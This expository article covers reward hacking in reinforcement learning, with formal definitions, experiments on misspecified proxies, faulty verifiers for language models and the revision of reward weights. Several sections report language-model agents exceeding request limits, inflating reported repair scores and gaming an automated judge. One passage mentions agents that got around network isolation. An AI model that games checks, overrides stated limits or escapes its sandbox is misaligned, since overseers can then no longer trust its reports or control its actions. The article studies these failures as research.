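# Reward hacking and goal misalignment in reinforcement learning, and revising reward weights and targets to counter them

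## Reinforcement learning and the numbers inside a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. A designer writes or trains the rule that produces the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns more of it. Engineers have used the method to play Go and poker, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. It is attractive because the designer only has to specify what counts as success, and the program works out how to achieve it. Leaving that part to the program also leads to a characteristic failure, in which the program finds a way to earn reward that the designer did not foresee and would not accept. One response is to change the numbers inside the reward function.

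### States, actions and return

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. In a board game, the state is the position and the action is a legal move. For a robot arm, the state might include joint positions, joint velocities and a camera image, and the action might set each joint's acceleration. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Many tasks divide into episodes, runs with a definite end, such as one game or one drive. Researchers usually formalise this as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, often with some randomness.

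The quantity that matters to the algorithm is the return, the total reward over a run. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return; with γ = 0.99 it adds about 0.90. Because chance plays a part, the same policy earns different returns on different runs, so the algorithm aims at the average, or expected return:

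J(π) = E[G], the mean of G over the runs that policy π produces.

Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* give the example of a car that receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy that reaches the destination nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. An algorithm that maximises expected return will therefore choose this dangerous policy over staying parked, although the people concerned would rather the car stayed where it was. If the designer had set the reward for a crash to −100, the dangerous policy would have had an expected return of −1 and correctly ranked below staying parked. But even with the heavier penalty, a policy that crashes once in twenty runs has an expected return of 4.5, and the designer may not want that policy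 either.

The example holds in general. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a measure of performance ranks every possible policy, and that a different measure will usually rank them differently. Better optimisation doesn't fix a bad ranking, because it only finds the top-ranked policy more reliably.

### Why the reward is a proxy

The true objective is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which is a reward function that stands in for the true objective. Designers use proxies because the true objective is rarely available as a signal at every step, and often not available as a signal at all.

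Part of the trouble is that aims such as keeping passengers comfortable can't be measured directly, as Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They propose replacing each aim with something measurable, such as seconds for trip time, a satisfaction score for comfort, and peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for avoiding collisions. But a high peak doesn't always mean a collision, since an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also produces one.

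A reward function for driving is also hard to design because so many things matter. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and the effects on everybody outside the car. A designer has to identify all of these, put numbers on them and combine them into one figure, and the agent has no incentive to protect anything the designer leaves out.

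Much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at the end, when the car has or hasn't reached its destination, and an agent that receives no reward until then learns slowly. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for behaviour that looks like progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving that they reviewed. One of those reward functions included a seemingly prudent penalty for changing lanes, but moving over is the safe course when a pedestrian near the car starts behaving unpredictably.

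Shaping can go wrong even in a toy problem. Suppose an agent must cross a grid of cells to a goal. If it receives −1 for every step until it arrives, its undiscounted return is minus the travel time, and the best policy is the fastest route. Knox compares this with a reward of +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. Under the second reward, the agent can keep collecting +1 by repeatedly stepping away and back without ever arriving, even though this reward looks more helpful than the first.

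Proxies include hand-written formulas and, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), reward functions that an algorithm infers from human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent. For language models, Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) stands in for working code.

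An incomplete proxy reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than a set that is actually better. If only the attic is rewarded, cleaning it alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer to have the two rooms cleaned.

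### Weights and targets

Most hand-written rewards have the same shape. The designer picks several components, gives each a weight and adds them up:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this weighted sum as the typical form in its field, with components such as safety, efficiency and comfort. Lunar Lander, a standard practice problem, also uses it. The agent must land a simulated probe on a pad. The reward increases when the probe approaches the pad or touches it with its legs, and decreases with speed and tilt. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, give the default weights as 100 each for distance, speed and tilt, and 10 for leg contact. Burning fuel also reduces the reward, and a separate reward at the end depends on whether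 the probe lands or crashes.

Some reward functions have implicit weights. Knox reproduces a driving reward, published by Min and colleagues in 2019, as an "unweighted" sum. It subtracts 10 for a collision, adds 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle and subtracts 0.25 for a lane change. These constants act as weights because, leaving the other terms aside, twenty overtakes offset one collision.

Only the proportions between weights affect which policy is best, so weights of 1 and 10 rank behaviour exactly as weights of 5 and 50 do. Shi and Knox use this fact to remove one unknown from the problem. In practice, the overall scale can still affect learning. Dierkes and colleagues note that Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, is sensitive to scale because the size of the rewards influences how much the agent explores. Each component of the weighted sum can itself be a curved or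 abrupt function of what the agent does, which makes the sum more flexible than it looks, and the designer can still see how much each component contributes.

The tracking form is one such curved function, and it is common where the agent must reach or hold a particular value. For a single quantity x, such as a car's speed, it is

r = −q(x − g)² − ku²

Here g is the target, which control engineers call the setpoint, and q is the weight on missing it. The second term penalises control effort u, such as hard use of the throttle, at a rate k. With a target of 30 metres per second, q set to 1 and effort ignored, the agent loses 4 per step at 28 metres per second and 100 at 20, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately. *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy* (Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for several quantities at once and, as is customary in control theory,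 reverses the sign to write it as a cost to minimise.

The target defines what counts as a miss, and the weight sets how much a miss matters relative to everything else in the reward. Mustafa and colleagues describe a car whose desired speed is safe on a normal road but unsafe once the friction changes. Its target is then, in their words, "aimed too high to be achieved safely".

### Reward hyperparameters and algorithm settings

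A hyperparameter is a number that the designer sets and the training process does not learn. Reward weights and targets are both hyperparameters, and Mustafa and colleagues call them that. The learning algorithm also has hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy. Changing the learning rate affects only how well training finds the best policy, while changing a reward hyperparameter can change which policy is best.

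The discount factor, γ, is hard to assign to either group. Dierkes and colleagues, like most practitioners, list it with the algorithm's settings, but it appears in the formula for return, and changing it can reorder the policies just as changing a weight can.

The best reward weights can depend on the algorithm's settings. Dierkes and colleagues trained agents on Lunar Lander while varying one algorithm setting and one reward weight at a time, with 100 values for each and ten training runs for every pair. The best weight on distance depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, while the best weight on tilt hardly changed. They also trained a simulated humanoid to walk as far as possible. With default values it reached a median score of 3273. Tuning only the reward weights raised the score to 5284, tuning only the algorithm raised it to 4881, and tuning both together raised it to 6033.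 A designer who sees poor behaviour therefore cannot assume that the reward is at fault, since the same reward may do well under better algorithm settings.

Most designers set the numbers in a reward function by trial and error, adjusting them after seeing what the agent learns. In a survey that Knox reports, 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites earlier work by Booth and colleagues in which people struggled to tune as few as four weights, even in very small problems.

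### Constraints, costs and thresholds

Some requirements fit badly into a weighted sum, because a sum lets a gain in one place make up for a loss in another. A designer who does not want collisions traded against overtaking can state a constraint, a limit on behaviour that stands apart from the reward. It has two parts. The cost is a separately measured quantity that should stay small, for instance 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for a run without. The threshold is the largest expected cost that the designer will accept. With a threshold of 0.01, the constraint permits a collision in at most 1% of runs, and no amount of reward excuses a policy that exceeds it. (In control theory "cost" often means no more than negative reward, as in the tracking formula; the cost in a constraint is a measurement of its own.)

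A constrained Markov decision process combines a reward to maximise with limits of this sort. Constraints can also be logical statements. Mustafa and colleagues write theirs in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay below this value" or "reach this value within so many seconds", and keep them separate from the reward that the agent optimises.

Computed risk is the estimated probability, expected amount or severity of constraint violations under a given policy. A mismatch occurs when the computed risk exceeds the designer's limit, such as when the estimated collision probability is 3% and the limit is 1%.

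### High scores and bad behaviour

Goal misalignment occurs when an agent behaves as if pursuing something other than the true objective, whatever the cause. The term covers both small and serious failures. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, gives a small example in which a model misses the context and advises somebody to walk to a car wash.

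Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers or ignores the true objective. Dierkes and colleagues found that the default reward for a simulated robot arm that wipes dirt from a table made this possible. An arm that left some dirt and kept touching the table until the episode ended could earn more than one that finished quickly. When they tuned the reward weights and the algorithm together, the policies had a median wiping score of 136 out of a possible 142, against 132 when they tuned the algorithm alone. Under the default reward, however, the jointly tuned policies scored lower, at 127 against 134. The differences are modest, but a designer who compared the policies only by default reward would have chosen the ones that wiped less well.

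Better weights helped there, but they don't always help. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested reweighting in a racing game, using reward functions written by a language model. The researchers took two rewards that had produced poor drivers, adjusted only the weights so that the scores agreed more closely with those of a successful reward, and retrained the agents. The new weights improved the driving in one case but were not enough in the other.

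A mismatch between computed risk and its limit is evidence that something is wrong, but it could come from a badly chosen weight, an unreachable target, a missing component or failed training. What can a designer learn from the mismatch when an agent scores well but behaves badly, and when does changing the numbers in the reward function help?

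## Reward hacking: high reward without the intended result

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

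The training algorithm worked, but the assumption about the score was wrong. It was a reasonable assumption to make about people, who presumably hit most of their targets on the way to the finish. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms, so anyone who read only the benchmark would have concluded that this agent raced better than humans.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the scoring is flawed, and the agent earns points through behaviour that the rules allow but the designer never wanted, as in the boat race. In the second, the scoring is reasonable, but a glitch or gap in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge. The usual remedy is a new reward for bad scoring and a repair to the environment for a glitch. The boundary is fuzzy, though, as OpenAI could have fixed the boat race either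 by rewarding progress along the course or by stopping the targets from reappearing.

### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. Write P(π) for the expected proxy return of a policy π, and T(π) for its expected true return. The proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

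Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In the boat race, π finishes the course and π′ circles in the lagoon. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to two policies that differ in true return.

Wrong weights don't always make a proxy hackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen that the robot cleans are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, while the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2, so cleaning more rooms is always better, and the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable. It gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner prefers a clean kitchen (3 against 2.5).

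That robot has only eight plans to choose from. Most learning algorithms search a much larger set, because a policy can also act at random, taking one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. For the set of all such stochastic policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem excludes trivial rewards, which give every policy the same return. For a finite set of policies, however, they proved that there is always a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and still can't be hacked.

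*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the finite result. The result fails when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line. With only two policies, the counts always lie on a line, and two rewards that each distinguish between the policies must rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders.

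A small example shows why randomness matters so much. An agent chooses once between A, B and C. The pattern of returns comes from Skalse and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 2 |
| Always B | 2 | 1 |
| Always C | 1 | 1 |
| A with probability 0.25, otherwise C | 1.5 | 1.25 |

If the agent can only use the first three policies, the proxy is unhackable, because it gives B and C the same return but never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. The proxy becomes hackable if the agent can randomise, because it can then use the fourth policy, which has a higher proxy return than always choosing B (1.25 against 1) but a lower true return (1.5 against 2).

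The general proof relies on the same freedom. A stochastic policy can shift slightly in any direction, by making some action in some state a little more likely. Unless the two rewards improve in exactly the same directions, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. This is still true when considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still allow small shifts.

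The theorem is discouraging for a designer who sets reward weights, but it gives little information about how serious an error is. Any error in the weights' proportions that changes the ranking of stochastic policies makes the reward hackable, whether the reversal leads to a slightly lower score or a person's death.

### Incompetent agents and untested proxies

Hackability depends only on the two reward functions and the set of policies, not on what any trained agent does. A proxy that nobody has optimised hard enough to cause trouble is still hackable if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They also call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it is symmetric. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return can make a proxy hackable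 even if training would never reach that policy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

Incompetence is different from reward hacking. A boat that keeps running into the bank races badly and also gets a low score, so it lacks the high reward that marks reward hacking. But the definition compares pairs of policies, and even a clumsy agent will score higher on the proxy than some policy that does better on the true objective. We therefore need to know which policy to compare the clumsy agent with before calling it a reward hacker.

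*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Under this definition, a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy, so an agent that is mediocre but still better than the base policy does not qualify.

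This definition correctly excludes an untested proxy, since no hacking has occurred until an optimised policy does worse than the base policy. But read literally, it counts some incompetence as hacking, such as a training run that failed and left the agent worse than the base policy on both rewards. It also misses an agent that exploits its reward but still beats a very poor base policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that an exploit can raise the proxy while leaving the quality of the work unchanged.

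A practical test for reward hacking is to measure the proxy and true returns before and after optimisation, and check whether the proxy return rose while the true return fell or stayed the same. This test excludes failed training runs and goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a wrong goal from a reward that was correct in training.

### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the objective across the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic controller that steers a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. The objective is a short total commute. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to park its cars on the motorway's on-ramps, so that nobody can merge and slow down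 the main flow. Human drivers almost never do this, so ordinary driving data doesn't show that average speed can rise while commutes get longer.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy reward can first raise the true return and then lower it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this account, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls, and each reward increases in one fixed direction across it. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If this is less than a right angle from the true reward's direction, early progress raises both returns. When the policy reaches a wall, it must turn and follow it, and the new direction may lower the true return.

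Suppose an agent has a twelve-hour shift and starts out idle. An hour of real work earns 1 on both the proxy reward and the true reward, while an hour spent on a trick earns 2 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. At first the agent fills its idle time with both activities, in proportion to their proxy reward per hour, until it spends 4 hours on work and 8 on the trick. The proxy return is now 20 and the true return is 4, and both have risen throughout. With no idle time left, the agent can increase its proxy return only by replacing work with the trick. Once it has replaced all the work, the proxy return is 24 and the true return is 0.

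More optimisation doesn't always do this kind of damage. The closer the two uphill directions are, the less likely a wall is to turn the agent the wrong way. Wahi points out that a scoring rule that adds the same constant to every result can be badly miscalibrated but harmless, because the ranking stays the same. Wahi also warns against using distance from the starting policy to measure danger, since a policy may move far from the start and still be scored accurately, while an exploit may lie very close to it.

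### The 2022 experiments on misspecified rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, systematically tested the effect of optimisation in four simulated environments: motorway traffic with some autonomous cars, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these environments, trained agents on each, and measured the results with a true reward that the agents never received.

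Pan and colleagues sorted the faults in proxy rewards into three kinds. A misweighted proxy has the right components in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for acceleration. An ontological error substitutes the wrong concept for the right one, such as average speed for commute time. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speed only on its motorways and pushes the congestion into local streets. The table shows what happened to the true reward in their experiments.

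| Environment | Kind of fault | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighted | Acceleration penalised too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighted | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong concept | Speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
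| COVID | Misweighted | Health cost penalised too lightly | No | No |
| COVID | Wrong concept | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighted | Movement weighted too lightly | No | No |
| Riverraid | Wrong concept | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Wrong concept | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of the five it fell suddenly. Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four that used the wrong concept. Nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a rate, but the difference matters when trying to repair a reward by changing its weights. A larger penalty can fix the lane-change proxy, but no weight on average speed will make it measure commute time.

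Pan and colleagues made agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In the traffic simulation with speed as the proxy, small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Beyond a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a phase transition. A designer can't foresee the failure by extending the trend from smaller models.

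Laidlaw and colleagues later reused several of these environments and measured the loss in true return. In traffic, a policy modelled on human driving had a true return of −2,280. Training on the speed proxy lowered this to −57,380, while training on the true reward raised it to −930. In the pandemic simulation, the corresponding returns were −12.26, −29.57 and −2.65. These figures compare finished policies and do not show the jump as networks grow.

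Longer training could also lower the true reward. On the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell. The table lists the same proxy as harmless, so a fault that doesn't appear with a larger network may still appear with more training. In traffic, the true reward also fell when Pan and colleagues let the agent choose its acceleration more precisely, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

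A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again at the point of highest proxy reward, using 30 runs each time. It was positive in most cases, even where reward hacking occurred. They also tested automatic detectors that compared a suspect policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, with less than a 60% chance of ranking a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

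Whether some of these results are failures depends on whose objective counts as the true one. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as the patient's expected bill, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and by that standard the larger networks did worse. A patient who could easily afford the insulin would say the larger networks did better. Agents in Riverraid also found an exploit that belongs to the other category in *AI Finds A Way*. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, and some agents used a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running.

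Weakening the optimisation is one way to limit the damage. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the faulty proxies but penalised states and actions that are rare under the base policy. This prevented the collapse, though it didn't add what was missing from the proxies. With the best penalty they tried, the traffic return rose to −1,150, better than human-like driving and close to the result of training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the best result was −10.24, slightly better than the base policy but far below the −2.65 achieved with the true reward.

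### Robots that choose among more candidates

The agents of 2022 found their exploits during training. By 2026, many systems also search for good behaviour while running. In best-of-N selection, a fixed policy proposes several actions, a program called a verifier scores them, and the system carries out the highest-scoring one. This can exploit errors in the score without any change to the policy.

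*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulation with a robot policy that takes camera images and ordinary-language instructions as input. A verifier predicted the outcome of each candidate action and weighted safety and task progress equally. The researchers then introduced errors into its predictions, such as randomly shifting objects' positions by about 10 centimetres, and rescored the chosen actions with an accurate simulator.

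When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and objects were displaced, it succeeded in 50% of runs choosing among 5 candidate actions and in 10% choosing among 75. In another task, placing a frying pan, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the average predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. With a perfect verifier, the robot could complete the frying-pan task every time. With more candidates, the verifier is more likely to overrate a bad action, and the selection rule then picks the overrated actions.

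These are extreme cases. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks after seeing the results because they showed the effect, and each single-task figure rests on ten runs, so the soda result is a fall from five successes to one. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 with a flawed verifier raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with a perfect verifier. The flawed verifier therefore still helped on average, but achieved only about half of the possible gain. It achieved even less of the possible reduction in violations, which fell from 10.3% of runs to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% with a perfect verifier.

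Khattar and colleagues also distinguished two ways the robot can choose an unsafe action. In the first, the verifier predicts the violation, but the action's progress score outweighs the safety penalty, a problem that changing the weights can address. In the second, the verifier fails to predict the violation, so a heavier safety weight doesn't help. To isolate these missed violations, they discarded every candidate that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. With displaced objects, the number of decisions that led to a missed violation rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

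Refitting the two weights had mixed results. In one group of human-safety tasks, where the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, the new weights raised safe completion from 68% to 86%. Across 57 tasks with the same error that were not used for fitting, it rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8%. For displaced objects, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero. Safe completion rose slightly, from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

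Editing a prompt can have a similar effect to selection. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt told the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Language models trained against faulty checkers

Developers train many language models by having a program check each answer and return a reward. Outside mathematics and code, these checkers are often rough, and usually nobody can measure how inaccurate they are. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where the inaccuracy can be measured. The model receives a decision by an access-control system, which allows or blocks an action based on ten features such as the tool, the target and the user's role.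 The model must explain the decision by citing the features responsible. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each case. The true reward is high when the model cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact checker and against seven kinds of degraded checker. The exact checker also scored every answer, without affecting the training. The model started with a true reward of 0.731. Two results for the same checker in the table come from two runs with different random seeds.

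| Checker used in training | Fault | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | No penalty for citing irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Counts relevant features and ignores the rest | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
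| 30% noise | Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the system's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Another model reads the citations | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker led to a clear case of reward hacking. It tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and a model can always pass that test by citing nearly every feature. In the first run, the checker's score reached 0.940 on new cases, while the true reward fell to 0.667. A typical answer late in training cited eight features when three were enough.

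The outcome-only checker failed in another way. Almost every answer gave the right decision and earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no information about which answers were better. The true reward stayed near its starting value. The model had not learned to exploit anything, but a designer who saw only the perfect score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Several faulty checkers did little or no harm. Removing one important rule from a checker's copy of the access rules changed its decision in 10% of all situations, yet models trained with a rule missing did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, this is because the training method uses comparisons between answers, and an outdated checker gives wrong scores but still mostly ranks better answers above worse ones.

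They therefore measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two answers higher. In their first set of experiments, the loss of true reward followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which the answers earned different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that scored answers too generously and 0.77 for those that scored them too harshly. A generous checker does more damage because it rewards a bad habit the model can learn, while a harsh one mostly leaves good answers unrewarded.

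Arunkumar and colleagues got different constants when they repeated the experiments with different software and a second model. Generous checkers again did more damage than harsh ones. The sufficiency checker lowered the true reward in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

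Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this kind of training makes a model's answers less accurate. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of a model's answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are correct. After further training, it accepts 80%, but two fifths of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.80, while the share of correct answers has fallen to 48%. In general, the share of correct answers falls whenever the growing proportion of errors among accepted answers outweighs the rise in acceptance. This growth can reinforce itself, because the more often the model produces accepted errors, the more of the training signal comes from them.

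Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone. If the checker gives the same rewards in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in one where some accepted answers are wrong, the prompts, answers, rewards and model updates will follow the same pattern in both. A monitor that sees only these can't tell the two worlds apart. The designer needs another source of information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of answers.

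### Rule-breaking learned from ordinary rewards

The rewards in the examples so far mismeasured the work, but Shen (2026) shows in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* that an agent can learn to break rules even when the reward measures the work accurately. In one set of tasks, a language-model agent had to complete computing jobs using its own resources and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but nothing stopped the agent from exceeding it. The agent could complete every task within the rules, but extra requests let it finish more work and so earn more reward.

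In 12.5% of attempts before training, the agent broke the limit and earned more than any rule-abiding strategy could. After training on the task reward alone, it did so in 70.8%. The amount of real work also rose, from 0.675 to 0.908 on a scale where 1 is full completion. When the agent had permission to use more requests, its work improved from 0.834 to 0.999. A developer who tracked only the quantity and quality of the work would have seen improvement.

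The true objective here includes the limit on requests, so the trained agent fits the definition of reward hacking even though its output was measured correctly. Shen also built a task closer to the boat race. In this task, the agent repaired software and published evidence that the repair worked. Training raised the reported score almost to its maximum, but the agent did less actual repair.

An agent can learn to break the rules even when only a quarter of its training data consists of tasks that reward doing so. An agent trained on this mixture at first broke the rules in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for an agent trained only on tasks that reward rule-breaking, after the same amount of training on those tasks. With continued training on the mixture, the rate reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

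Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward of any run that contained a violation. In theory, obeying the rules becomes the best policy if the penalty is larger than the difference between the highest reward available by breaking them and the highest available by obeying them. An agent trained with the penalty from the start made no profitable violations in 48 attempts and completed 91.7% of the restricted tasks safely, up from 72.9% before training. It also used extra requests when it had permission. Adding the penalty after the agent had learned to break the rules helped less. The method depends on a program that can recognise every violation, which Shen could guarantee because he had built the environments around the rules.

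Boundaries are harder to enforce in real systems. Shen cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents looking for solutions to their tasks got around network isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intended boundary may be clear in such a case, but a designer may not have anticipated the steps that cross it.

It remains uncertain whether larger language models are more prone to reward hacking, as larger networks were in 2022. Shen's main experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters, and Arunkumar and colleagues trained no larger model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on a tool-use benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the tasks 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. This suggests an effect of additional training in one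 family of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* declines to infer a general effect of size from differences between models.

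## Telling a wrong reward from other causes of misaligned behaviour

An agent can behave badly even when its reward function ranks every behaviour correctly, in which case new weights or targets are unlikely to help. A designer should therefore find out why the agent misbehaved before changing them.

A hypothetical robot carries parcels through an office to a reception desk. It earns 10 points for each delivery, and loses 1 for every minute it takes and 2 for every person it bumps into. A quiet route takes six minutes. A crowded corridor takes three, but the robot bumps into one person on each trip. The staff would rather wait longer for their parcels than be bumped into, but the robot uses the corridor.

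The simplest explanation is a wrong reward. If the penalty for a bump is too small, the robot takes the corridor because it earns more reward there than on the quiet route. The misweighted proxies that Pan and colleagues tested had this kind of fault.

A second possibility is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal that earned just as much reward in training. If the desk stood at the end of the corridor in every training building, the robot may have learned to go to the end of the corridor. It would then drive past the desk in a building where the desk is somewhere else.

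Training may also have failed to produce a good policy. The robot might have tried the quiet route too rarely to learn that it yields more reward.

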